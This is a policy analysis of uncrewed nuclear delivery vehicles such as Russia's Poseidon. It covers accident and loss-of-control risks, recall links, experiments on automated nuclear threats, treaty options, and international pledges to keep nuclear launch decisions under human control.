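Horowitz and colleagues treat this as the worst case, but a less likely one. The intruder would probably need to defeat the controls on both the warhead and the steering. However, a hijacked weapon might cause a crisis just by appearing in B's main harbour. The broader idea that a third party could trigger a war between states is older than unmanned weapons. In a presentation on nuclear terrorism, Hayes quotes the strategist Robert Ayson, who wrote in 2010 that a terrorist attack could just possibly lead to a massive nuclear exchange between states.

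### The wrong target

A weapon can also run its software correctly and still hit something its owner never meant to attack. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a delivery vehicle able to choose its own target could escalate a conflict by mistake, or even strike an uninvolved country. If a state meant to hit a warship but its weapon destroyed a port, the victim would have little reason to believe that the strike on the port was an accident. It would probably respond to the destruction of the port rather than to the smaller attack its enemy had planned.

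Automated systems have misidentified targets even with people supervising them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The operators had the final say over firing, but they trusted the incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found that trusting the system without question was normal among Patriot crews. Software that follows fixed rules works well in predictable conditions but often badly in new ones, and the conditions of a nuclear war at sea would be almost entirely new.

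For Poseidon, this danger depends mostly on whether Russia really expects it to hunt aircraft carriers by itself.

### A weapon still under way during ceasefire talks

On 8 January 1815, British and American armies fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Ghent, because the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic. A slow nuclear weapon could likewise strike after the two sides had agreed to peace. Horowitz and colleagues point out that if Poseidon cannot be called back, Russia would be trying to end the war while one of its nuclear weapons was still travelling to the United States.

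Suppose Russia releases one from the Barents Sea, about two days from New York at the claimed top speed, and the two governments agree to stop fighting after 20 hours. Russia's leaders then have three choices, all of them bad:

- They can send a recall order, if the vehicle can receive one. They may not find out whether it worked.
- They can warn the United States and give the vehicle's route so that the US Navy can try to destroy it. This would expose the secrets of the weapon, and the news that a nuclear strike was on its way might end the talks.
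- They can say nothing and hope that the vehicle fails. If it does not, the United States loses a city after a ceasefire and will probably conclude that the talks were a trick.

A ballistic missile reaches its target before ceasefire talks can begin. Releasing Poseidon closer to its target would shorten its journey, but it would still take longer than a missile. More vehicles would make the problem worse, because a ceasefire would be at risk until Russia had accounted for all of them. If Russia had released six from Khabarovsk towards different ports and recalled five, the sixth could still break the ceasefire.

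Burevestnik could cause the same problem for a shorter time. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Showcases Nuclear Capabilities* reports that Russia notified Washington of the missile's 15-hour test flight in October 2025, as bilateral agreements required. In a war, Russia would not give notice of a launch, and the missile might stay in the air through many hours of negotiation. If the missile could accept a recall order, the order would be easier to deliver than one sent underwater, because radio works far better in air than in seawater.

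### Recall or protection from hacking

A link that lets a government recall a weapon also gives an enemy something to attack. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* explains that nobody can recall or deactivate a nuclear missile after launch because governments chose to leave out such a link, for fear of electronic sabotage. The lack of a link is a much bigger drawback for a weapon that spends days or months away from its base.

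| Design | If contact fails | What a hacker could do through the link | If leaders agree on a ceasefire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant two-way link | The owner finds out quickly | Steer, stop or fire the weapon, with the right codes | The owner can recall it and get confirmation |
| Listening at set times | The owner may not know for hours or days | Send false orders at those times | The owner can send a recall but may get no reply |
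| Listening only for an order to stop | The attack continues | Stop the attack, but not start one | The owner can send a recall but may get no reply |
| No link after release | There is no contact to lose | Nothing, though malware loaded earlier could still act | The attack continues |

For a weapon released after the decision to attack, the best compromise may be a link that accepts only an order to stop. A hacker could then use the link to weaken the owner's deterrent but not to start a war. This design does not work for a weapon that waits on patrol for permission to strike, because its link must also carry the attack order. Without a link, the weapon either could not attack or would attack according to its own programmed rules.

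Nuclear forces must always be able to fire when ordered and must never fire otherwise. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied accidents in the American nuclear force, described this conflict and thought it effectively impossible to guarantee both. Horowitz and colleagues call it the "always-never dilemma". When orders stop arriving, an unmanned vehicle has to follow a rule written in advance. A state that fears a disarming strike will be tempted to favour "always", because an enemy that could imitate a recall signal might disable all the state's weapons at sea. Codes and other technical safeguards can make the signal harder to imitate, but they cannot help if the genuine signal never arrives.

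### How small risks add up

Even a very reliable vehicle becomes a concern if a state sends enough of them on patrol. Let p be the chance that the owner loses control during one patrol. The chance that a patrol ends safely is then 1 − p, and the chance that N patrols all end safely is (1 − p)^N, if each is independent of the others. The chance of losing control at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A state that keeps four vehicles at sea at all times and replaces each one every two months completes 24 patrols a year, or 240 in ten years. If p is 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one loss of control over the ten years is about 21 percent. These inputs are invented, as are the others in the table. The last column is for 30 vehicles at sea, the number that Russia reportedly aims to build, according to the naval analyst Norman Polmar, cited in Asia Times. No navy could keep all of its vehicles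 at sea, so that column is an extreme case.

| Chance of losing control per patrol (invented) | 24 patrols | 240 patrols | 1,800 patrols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 21% | 83% |
| 1% | 21% | 91% | Almost 100% |

Losing control is much less serious than nuclear war. If one loss in a hundred led to nuclear war (another invented figure), the chance of nuclear war over the ten years would be about 0.24 percent, compared with a 21 percent chance of losing control. That is still a high risk to accept for a weapon whose military value is doubtful.

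The formula also assumes that patrols fail independently and that p stays the same, and neither is likely. Crews and engineers learn from early mistakes, which should make later patrols safer. If all the vehicles run the same software, several may fail together, as the F-22s did. For a given p, shared faults make it less likely that a state will have any failure at all, but a failure could involve the whole fleet during a crisis.

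No state could show by trials alone that p is low enough. To keep the ten-year risk in this example below 1 percent, p would have to be below about 1 in 24,000. Demonstrating that with 95 percent confidence would take more than 70,000 patrols without a single loss of control, or nearly 3,000 years at 24 patrols a year. Engineers would have to rely on component tests and analysis, which can miss combinations of events that nobody thought of. Furgolle (2026) judges that fully autonomous military operations under water are still at an "embryonic stage" and notes that the vehicles are complex to maintain.

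### Could an unmanned force calm a frightened state?

The opposing case is that unmanned weapons on long patrols could let a frightened state's leaders wait out an uncertain warning, as Soviet officers hoped Perimeter would let their own leaders do. The state's leaders would also have less reason to give launch authority to more people.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, applies to AI the claim that insecure states accept more risk from automation, which gives this case some theoretical support. If the claim holds, an unmanned force that made its owner feel secure might reduce the pressure to automate the launch decision, which would be much more dangerous. Horowitz acknowledges that militaries have only begun to bring AI into nuclear systems and that there is too little evidence for an empirical assessment.

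The need for such reassurance could also grow. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate missile submarines reliably could make a state less confident that it could retaliate, though finding a whole fleet at once would still be very hard.

One problem with the stabilising case is that a weapon can reassure leaders who believe it is reliable and still be prone to accidents. Horowitz describes an early "hype" period in which people expect more of a new technology than it can deliver, and later periods in which they may trust it too little. States could therefore be most overconfident about their unmanned vehicles in the first years of patrols, when the vehicles are least reliable.

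An unmanned nuclear weapon on patrol may reassure the country that owns it but alarm its rival. Horowitz and colleagues list drones' ability to circle close to their targets and strike quickly as an advantage, but the targeted country would see a force well placed for a surprise attack. They also mention Glenn Snyder's "stability-instability paradox", the idea that leaders who feel safe from nuclear attack may take more risks in smaller conflicts. If Russia were surer of its deterrent, it might be less likely to launch nuclear weapons on a false alarm but more likely to start conflicts with its neighbours.

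Finally, most nuclear states can get the same reassurance from crewed submarines or mobile missiles. Russia has both, so Poseidon can reassure it only a little more. The argument is stronger for a small nuclear state that cannot afford a submarine fleet and fears losing its whole arsenal in one attack. Such a state would gain the most from an unmanned force, but it would probably also run it least safely, because it would have less money for testing and fewer ways to stay in contact with a vehicle far from home.

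Thomas Siu suggested in 2022 that Poseidon could become a semi-autonomous second-strike weapon if Russia connected it to Perimeter, according to Asia Times. Poseidon's slowness would hardly matter for retaliation, and Russian leaders could be more confident that a surprise attack would be punished. But Perimeter is meant for a war in which those leaders may be dead. Vehicles sent on its order would still be crossing the ocean days later, perhaps with nobody left with the authority or means to stop them.

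### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

Some leaders might want automation because it is frightening. Political scientists often compare a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window will probably win, because only the other driver can then avoid a crash. Similarly, a nuclear-armed enemy may doubt a leader's threat to launch, because both sides know that carrying it out would be suicidal. Automating the launch could make the threat more believable, because a computer would carry it out regardless of the consequences.

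Horowitz and colleagues doubted that this would work in practice. Automation is in software, which is hard to show to an enemy, so a leader might give up control without being able to prove it. The state would then have lost flexibility without gaining any influence over its opponent.

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments, first reported in *Out of the Loop*. The experiments concerned automated launch decisions, not unmanned vehicles, so they bear only indirectly on weapons like Poseidon. The scenario takes place in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Putin then makes one of three kinds of threat:

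- **Ambiguous:** he warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia and says that Russia could detect it, without mentioning nuclear weapons.
- **Explicit, under human control:** he says that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack.
- **Explicit and automated:** he makes the same threat, but says that AI will launch the weapon automatically if Russia's warning systems detect the attack.

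For both explicit threats, participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. The researchers measured credibility by asking how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat, and effectiveness by asking whether participants would support Britain in defying it.

The first study, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the British public. Everyone read the ambiguous threat and then one of the explicit ones, so about 400 people saw each explicit threat. After the explicit threats, the share who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35 percent to 56 percent, and support for defying Putin fell from 54 percent to 45 percent. The explicit threats also worked against Russia by increasing support for higher military spending and reducing support for nuclear disarmament.

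Automating the threat added to its effect. Participants who read the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the human-controlled one, and the risk of accidental nuclear use more than 13 points higher. Of those who read the automated threat, 20 percent strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group. Automation made no significant difference to support for military spending or disarmament, possibly because an explicit nuclear threat of either kind had already shifted opinion nearly as far as it would go.

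The wording may have contributed to these results, since participants in the automated group read that a computer, instead of Putin, would make the final decision. The second study, in February 2024, dropped that sentence and its counterpart in the human-controlled version. Among about 1,060 members of the public, the automated threat was still more credible. It also seemed to make people less willing to defy Putin, but this difference was not statistically significant.

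The third study, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of the British Parliament. Because the sample was small, each MP responded to all three threats, with the two explicit threats in random order.

| MPs' responses | Ambiguous | Explicit, human control | Explicit, automated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Effectiveness, on a seven-point scale (higher means less willing to defy) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
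| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | No figure | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The difference in how credible MPs found the automated and human-controlled threats was well within chance, and they saw no significantly greater risk of an accident with the automated one. But they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat, which is about ten people in a sample of 117.

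This result fits poorly with the theory that automation works by making a threat more believable. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), the published version of the research, suggests two explanations. MPs may have been less certain of their estimates for the automated threat and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought that backing down from a machine would be easier to explain to voters. Both are plausible, but Schwartz and Horowitz proposed them after seeing the data, and the difference could also be due to chance because the sample was small. Only the first study found clear effects on both credibility and effectiveness.

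The survey also told participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the automation, which removed the problem that Horowitz and colleagues raised in 2019. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge that verification would be extremely difficult in a real crisis, since no state is likely to share the source code of its launch system. States would also have a reason to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a threat can work as long as the target sees a reasonable chance that it is true. They call the effects "meaningful but modest", which seems fair for the public. The evidence is thinner for MPs, whose views matter more in a crisis.

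An unmanned weapon already at sea might be a more convincing commitment than software, because an enemy could sometimes detect it. The experiments did not test this, and a weapon that relies on hiding would be a poor signal. Schwartz and Horowitz also note a more troubling possibility, that fear of a malfunction could itself encourage the target to back down. A state that wanted to frighten its enemies would then have less reason to show that its weapons were under control.

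## Treaty bans and numerical limits

No treaty in force stops Russia from deploying Poseidon or limits how many it can build. New START, which expired in February 2026, did not cover the weapon, and the 1971 Seabed Treaty restricts only what a state places on the ocean floor. A new agreement could ban Poseidon or count it toward a general limit. Either approach would need a careful definition, because a loose description of an uncrewed nuclear weapon also fits an ordinary missile.

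### What New START covered

New START, whose full title begins *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, was in force from 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026, including a five-year extension, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. It set three limits for each country:

- 700 deployed intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers
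- 1,550 warheads, counting the actual number on each deployed missile but only one for each deployed bomber
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not

Other kinds of weapon did not count, whatever their range. Melamed and Rusten compared six new Russian weapons with the treaty's definitions. The Sarmat missile met one of the definitions, and the hypersonic glider Avangard counted because Russia mounts it on an intercontinental missile. Two others were shorter-range missiles of a kind the treaty was not meant to address. Poseidon and Burevestnik have the range of strategic weapons but met none of the definitions.

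The automated platforms that fell outside New START did so for reasons other than their lack of a crew. The treaty defined a heavy bomber as one that could fly more than 8,000 kilometres or carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles, and neither criterion mentions a pilot. The unmanned nuclear bomber that a Russian general predicted in 2012 would probably have counted.

Article V dealt with weapons the negotiators had not foreseen. If either country believed a new kind of strategic arm was emerging, it could raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the body that oversaw the treaty. The other country did not have to agree that the weapon counted, or stop deploying it in the meantime. Vaddi and Acton (2020), in *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, expected any attempt to use the clause to end in deadlock.

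According to Vaddi and Acton, Russia held that the treaty could cover Poseidon only if it were amended. Amendments needed ratification in both countries, so Russia could have blocked one. American officials also seem to have thought that the weapon was outside the limits, or at least that its status was doubtful. In 2019 they cited Russia's new weapons as one reason for not committing to extend the treaty, and the Biden administration later wanted to bring those weapons under limits. The two governments never had to settle the question, because Russia apparently did not put Poseidon on combat duty while the treaty was in force.

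### The Seabed Treaty

The *Treaty on the Prohibition of the Emplacement of Nuclear Weapons* (1971), usually known as the Seabed Treaty, took effect in May 1972. Russia and the United States are both parties. Each party promises not to "emplant or emplace" nuclear weapons on or under the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from a coast. The ban also covers launchers, storage sites and other structures designed specifically for such weapons.

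A Poseidon in transit does not break this promise, because nobody has placed it on the seabed. The treaty treats it the same as a crewed submarine carrying missiles.

A launcher fixed to the bottom of the open ocean would clearly be illegal, even if empty. The reported seabed launcher for Poseidon would therefore violate the treaty if Russia installed it in the mid-Atlantic. A docking or communications station that supported waiting weapons would probably be illegal too.

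The text of the Seabed Treaty does not settle whether Russia may leave a Poseidon resting unattached on the seabed to wait for an order. The ban applies to "any nuclear weapons", so another government could argue that Russia has emplaced a weapon if it leaves one in the same spot for months. Russia could reply that the vehicle can leave under its own power and is no more an installation than a submarine that has settled on the bottom for a while. Russia's argument seems somewhat stronger, since "emplace" suggests something fixed and the preamble includes a promise to respect the freedoms of the high seas.

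The ban does not apply to a coastal state within 12 miles of its own shore, so Russia could place Poseidon launchers along its coast. A further exemption lifts the ban for every state on the seabed beneath territorial waters, which most countries, including the United States, now claim out to 12 miles. This would let a country host an ally's weapons there. Read literally, the treaty does not even forbid Russia to leave a nuclear weapon on the seabed just outside New York harbour, although doing so would violate American sovereignty.

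A government that suspects a violation can observe the site, demand consultations and finally take the case to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The parties could amend the treaty to cover a resting vehicle, but the amendment would bind only the states that accepted it.

### The seabed ban in SALT II

The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II), signed in June 1979, set a stricter rule. Article IX banned ballistic and cruise missile launchers fixed to the seabed and mobile launchers that could move only in contact with it. The ban covered development, testing and deployment, and it applied to inland waters and to the coastal zone that the Seabed Treaty had left open.

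The treaty never took full legal effect. President Carter asked the Senate on 3 January 1980 to delay considering it, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, and the Senate never approved it.

SALT II is still a useful precedent because it shows that both governments were once willing to ban a way of deploying nuclear weapons before either had adopted it. But its wording would not have covered Poseidon. The treaty defined a cruise missile as a vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift. Poseidon is a torpedo, so it is neither a cruise missile nor a ballistic missile. Negotiators could fix this by banning seabed launchers for any nuclear-armed vehicle.

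Even then, the ban would not cover a Poseidon that travels through the water to a waiting place. The only mobile launchers SALT II covered were those that could not leave the bottom, which implies that a free-swimming vehicle was something different. This slightly supports the narrow reading of the Seabed Treaty, though an unratified agreement between two countries cannot settle the meaning of an earlier multilateral treaty.

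### Five designs for a new agreement

The table compares five ways to write a new agreement. "Caught by mistake" means weapons or vessels that the wording would cover but the negotiators did not intend to include.

| Design | What it defines | What it counts | Caught by mistake | Who gives up what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on all uncrewed nuclear platforms | A nuclear-armed vehicle with no crew | Nothing, since the limit is zero | Every nuclear missile, unless the text exempts them | Russia: Poseidon and Burevestnik. North Korea: Haeil. Others: a future option |
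| Ban on nuclear-powered delivery vehicles | An uncrewed weapon with a reactor for propulsion | Nothing, since the limit is zero | No known weapon | Russia: Poseidon and Burevestnik. United States: nothing it has |
| Ban on Poseidon alone | One type of vehicle | Nothing, since the limit is zero | Nothing | Russia: Poseidon. Others: nothing |
| Cap on carrier submarines | A submarine equipped to release such vehicles | Submarines or launch tubes | Test boats, and perhaps submarines that carry large unarmed drones | Russia: carriers above the cap |
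| One ceiling for all warheads | A nuclear warhead | Every warhead, including those in storage | Retired warheads awaiting dismantlement | Russia: its advantage in shorter-range weapons. United States: some of its reserve and probably a concession on missile defence |

**All uncrewed platforms.** This ban most directly addresses the danger described in the last section, but it is the hardest to write. Bugos (2023), in *Arms Control Tomorrow*, offers a working definition of a drone as a vehicle with no pilot, crew or passengers that is usually autonomous, controlled from the ground or "given a preprogrammed mission". Bugos did not intend this as treaty language. A treaty that used it to ban nuclear-armed drones could outlaw every cruise missile and arguably every ballistic missile, and no nuclear state would sign.

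A ban based on endurance works better than one based on whether a vehicle can return to base. Both would exempt ordinary missiles, but the return test would also exempt Poseidon, which is not meant to return. Suppose a treaty banned any uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicle able to travel for more than six hours. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, and an ordinary cruise missile with a range of 2,500 kilometres flies for about three hours. Burevestnik reportedly flew for 15 hours, and Poseidon would need days to cross an ocean. The six-hour limit is arbitrary, but the weapons on either side of it differ widely in endurance.

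Large conventional drones would still complicate a treaty, because some could probably carry a nuclear bomb after modest changes. The 1991 *START Treaty* addressed a similar problem by counting all cruise missiles of a given type as weapons once a country had tested or deployed one of them as a weapon. A drone treaty could likewise treat a whole type as nuclear once its owner had tested or deployed one with a nuclear weapon. The rule would fail if the owner kept the test secret, and it would discourage countries from giving a useful conventional drone a nuclear role only if they expected others to find out.

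A ban on nuclear-powered vehicles would be much easier to write. Vaddi and Acton define a nuclear-powered torpedo as "an unmanned, undersea, nuclear-powered weapon-delivery vehicle". This definition excludes crewed submarines, ordinary torpedoes and unarmed research vehicles. It applies whatever warhead the torpedo carries, so nobody has to prove that the warhead is nuclear. The ban would cover both of Russia's new weapons if it included a matching definition for cruise missiles. It might also restrain China, which American officials have described as "looking at" both kinds of weapon (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*, 2021).

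The reactor is only part of what makes Poseidon dangerous. A ban on reactors would not stop a state from putting a nuclear warhead on a battery-powered underwater drone or an unmanned bomber. North Korea's Haeil, which is not known to have a reactor, would not be covered. A reactor ban therefore suits the weapons Russia is building now better than those other states may build later.

A ban on Poseidon alone would avoid covering other weapons by accident, but Russia could evade it by building a slightly different vehicle under another name. SALT II addressed this problem for intercontinental missiles by counting a missile as a new type if its length, diameter, launch weight or payload differed by more than 5 percent from existing ones. A similar rule for Poseidon would have to start from official measurements, since published lengths differ by about a fifth. The treaty would also need to ban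 close variants, because otherwise Russia could escape the ban by changing one of these measurements by slightly more than 5 percent.

The deal would also be one-sided. Russia would give up a weapon it has worked on for decades and get nothing in return under the treaty itself, so the United States would have to offer something outside it, perhaps limits on missile defence.

**Carrier submarines.** A cap on carriers would let Russia keep its Poseidon nuclear torpedoes but limit how many it could send to sea at once. Russia has Belgorod and Khabarovsk, is building Orenburg and plans another boat. A cap of two boats would limit it to 12 loaded torpedoes if each boat held six. Any others would be reloads kept ashore, unless Russia found another way to launch them. Capping launch tubes instead of boats would be safer, because Russia could not get around the limit by building one very large carrier.

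Belgorod would be hard to classify because it has served as a test boat. New START addressed a similar problem by allowing each country up to ten test bombers. A new treaty could allow one test submarine and limit the number of live weapons it carries.

A cap would also reduce the risk of accidents by reducing the number of patrols, though it would not make each patrol safer. With the hypothetical 0.1 percent chance of losing control on each patrol, cutting the ten-year total from 240 patrols to 120 lowers the chance of losing control at least once from 21 percent to 11 percent.

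**All warheads.** Acton and colleagues propose that Russia and the United States limit their total warheads, regardless of type or location. New START's limits covered roughly 2,700 warheads on missiles, less than a quarter of the two countries' combined stocks at the time of the proposal. Under a total limit, negotiators would not have to decide whether Poseidon is a strategic weapon or define the vehicle. Each Poseidon warhead would count as one, whether aboard a submarine or in storage.

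Such a ceiling would do little to discourage Poseidon. If the limit were 4,000 warheads, arming 12 Poseidons would use 0.3 percent of it, and Russia could make room by scrapping 12 old warheads. The main bargain would be about other weapons. The Pentagon estimated that Russia had up to 2,000 nonstrategic warheads (roughly, those that cannot reach the other country's homeland), while the United States had about 230. Acton and colleagues concede that Russia has little interest in giving up this advantage and that the two countries do not yet have a workable way to verify a total limit.

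### Twelve Poseidons under New START's limits

Suppose Russia had two carriers with six Poseidon vehicles each, and a new treaty kept New START's limits but also covered Poseidon. The table shows how much of each limit the vehicles would use under different rules.

| Rule | Delivery vehicles (limit 700) | Warheads (limit 1,550) | Launchers and bombers (limit 800) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New START as written | 0 | 0 | 0 |
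| One warhead per vehicle | 12 (1.7%) | 12 (0.8%) | 12 (1.5%) |
| One warhead per vehicle, with two reloads on each carrier | 16 (2.3%) | 16 (1.0%) | 12 (1.5%) |
| Eight warheads charged per vehicle | 12 (1.7%) | 96 (6.2%) | 12 (1.5%) |

The row with reloads follows Vaddi and Acton, who noted conflicting reports on whether Khabarovsk would carry six or eight vehicles. If it had six launchers and eight vehicles, they would count six launchers, eight vehicles and eight warheads.

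Russia could have fitted the 12 vehicles in easily. In its last declaration under the treaty, for September 2022, it reported 540 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,549 warheads and 759 launchers and bombers. Adding 12 to each total would have broken only the warhead limit, by 11. Russia could have solved that by taking one warhead off each of 11 missiles. (The estimate of about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads is not comparable with these figures, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead.)

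The exchange would have given Russia more explosive power. Even at 2 megatons each, the lowest outside estimate, 12 Poseidon warheads would have a combined yield of 24 megatons, compared with 1.1 megatons for 11 warheads of 100 kilotons, a typical size for a submarine missile. New START did not count yield, so a very large warhead used up no more of the warhead limit than a small one.

Negotiators could discourage Russia from deploying Poseidon by counting each vehicle as more than one warhead. Earlier treaties often used such counting conventions. The 1991 START Treaty counted each Soviet bomber equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles as eight warheads, for up to 180 bombers, whereas New START counted any bomber as one. At eight warheads each, the 12 Poseidons would have put Russia 95 over the limit, requiring it to remove more warheads than a typical Borei submarine carries. Russia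 would resist such a rule, but it would be easier to accept than a ban because Russia could still keep Poseidon if it valued the weapon enough to give up other warheads.

When counting starts also matters. Under New START, a launcher for submarine missiles counted from the day its submarine was first in the water. The 1991 treaty also counted each launcher as holding a missile from that day. If either rule had covered Poseidon, Khabarovsk's launchers would have counted from 1 November 2025. Under the 1991 rule, six Poseidons would also have counted from that date, even if the submarine carried none.

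### Proposals for New START's successor

In November 2019, Melamed and Rusten made the more cautious of the two main proposals. They wanted to extend New START to 2026, raise Poseidon in the treaty's commission as a new kind of weapon, and write future agreements to cover such weapons. They argued that Sarmat and Avangard might enter service before 2026 and would then count under the extended treaty. Poseidon would probably come later, which would give the two governments time to negotiate about it. They also asked whether any of the new weapons were so dangerous that negotiators should try to ban them, but left the question open.

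They were right about the timing, and the two countries extended the treaty. But the commission was poorly suited to negotiating limits on Poseidon, because Russia could refuse any outcome it disliked. It also became harder to use. According to the Arms Control Association's *Toward a New Nuclear Arms Control Framework Arrangement*, the two countries postponed one of its meetings indefinitely in March 2020, during the pandemic, and Russia barred American inspectors in August 2022. The governments did not use the extra time from the extension to agree on limits for Poseidon.

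Vaddi and Acton went further in 2020 and drafted terms for a successor to New START. They would count nuclear-powered torpedoes under all three of that treaty's limits, with each torpedo counted as one warhead. They would ban nuclear-powered cruise missiles, including research and flight tests. They argue that one such missile, Burevestnik, adds little to Russia's other weapons and that its tests endanger people nearby. In August 2019 an accident, reportedly during an attempt to recover a crashed missile, killed five Russian scientists and released radiation.

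The same reasoning could support a ban on Poseidon, whose reactor could also end up on the seabed after a failed test. The best reasons for limiting it instead are probably practical. Poseidon travels on dedicated submarines, much as ballistic missiles do, so an existing system of limits can cover it with little change. Russia is also more likely to accept a limit than to give up a weapon for which it has already built a submarine.

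Vaddi and Acton also propose a stronger clause on new kinds of weapon. Any new kind with strategic range would count automatically, and the two governments would negotiate only about how to apply the rules. Each would also declare every year which new kinds it was developing and when it expected to deploy them. The clause would cover a long-range, battery-powered nuclear drone submarine, which their definition of a torpedo leaves out, but it would not apply to weapons that a country had deployed before the treaty took effect. Russia may well deploy Poseidon before then, so a successor treaty would have to name it in the main limits, as their proposal does.

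New START's rules on location would be useful in a successor treaty that covered Poseidon. New START required each country to base its strategic arms on its own territory, with an exception for the lawful passage of submarines. A Poseidon left for months on the seabed off another country would be hard to describe as passing through. Vaddi and Acton recommend basing the successor on New START's text. They do not make this argument about location, but such a treaty could close the gap in the Seabed Treaty with one added sentence.

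Part of their plan might work against their aim, though. They want fewer warheads per delivery vehicle than New START's ratio of about 2.2 to 1, so that Russia has less reason to put many warheads on vulnerable silo-based missiles. If the warhead limit became the tighter one, a weapon that carries a single warhead, such as Poseidon, would use up relatively little of it. Counting each Poseidon as several warheads would remove this advantage.

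Russia's more basic objection is likely to be that this treaty would limit Poseidon but not the American missile defences that Russia says led it to build the weapon. Vaddi and Acton answer that Washington will not accept binding limits on defences, so Russia has to choose between a treaty on offensive weapons and no treaty at all. They make the same point to Americans who want the treaty to include China or to cover Russia's shorter-range weapons. Their reasoning is sound, but New START expired without a successor of even this narrow kind. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 would have made any treaty difficult, whatever it left out.

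In 2021, Acton and colleagues followed this plan with a proposed treaty among China, Russia and the United States that would limit missile launchers and bombers. Their summary includes launchers for ground-launched cruise missiles, a category that would cover Burevestnik, but not torpedo launchers. Limits on Poseidon would still depend on a bilateral successor to New START, which they support.

Devyatkin (2026) suggests that a successor treaty could limit Poseidon and Burevestnik together with Dark Eagle, the US Army's conventionally armed hypersonic missile. This would offer Russia more than Vaddi and Acton's proposal, which would leave out Dark Eagle by exempting ground-launched gliders with ranges below 5,500 kilometres. Including it would make the bargain less one-sided, but the United States would have to limit a weapon it wants for conventional wars in order to restrain weapons that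 add little to Russia's nuclear forces.

What the United States gives up to get a Poseidon clause should be in proportion to the threat. According to *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026), without mutual limits the United States and Russia could field hundreds of additional nuclear weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. Twelve or even 30 Poseidons would be a small part of such a build-up. If Russia refused to include Poseidon, the United States would gain more from a treaty that limited everything else than from holding out for one that covered it.

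## International promises to keep the launch decision human

Several nuclear-armed states have promised that people will keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. These promises are not legally binding, and Russia has not joined any of them. The wording is loose enough that a state could keep every promise and still launch an unmanned nuclear submarine that nobody can call back.

### What states have promised

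The idea of keeping the launch decision human entered official policy only recently. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former US official Chris McGuire recalls suggesting at the White House in mid-2021 that the United States rule out using AI to make nuclear decisions. Defence officials found the suggestion odd and asked why anyone would do that. McGuire thinks a sentence on it got into the 2022 US nuclear policy review partly because those officials had more important things to argue about.

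In July 2022, Britain, France and the United States promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. They made the promise in a working paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It is the broadest of the promises because "informing" covers the warning and intelligence that leaders rely on, and "executing" covers what happens after they give the order. But a working paper only records the three countries' policy, and any of them could change that policy without breaking a treaty.

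The United States then tried to win wider support for the promise by including it in the first version of its political declaration on military AI, in February 2023, but the version it launched that November left the promise out. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) explain the omission in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Officials from countries without nuclear weapons worried that a promise of human control would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. The United States wanted their countries' support, so it dropped the clause. More than 50 countries have endorsed the declaration, which is not binding.

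A similar promise survived in the Blueprint for Action from the September 2024 summit, one of a series of international meetings on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Blueprint includes a point on "maintaining human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, counts 63 countries that endorsed it. Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States are among them, but China and India are not.

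On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This statement is narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers only the decision, not the steps before and after it. The two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he "wouldn't call it an agreement". He still considered it a success because it is difficult to get even one matching sentence from China on nuclear weapons.

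### The UN resolution and how nuclear states voted

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command on 1 December 2025. Mexico led the drafting. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), "demands" that people keep control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, whether or not those systems use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding.

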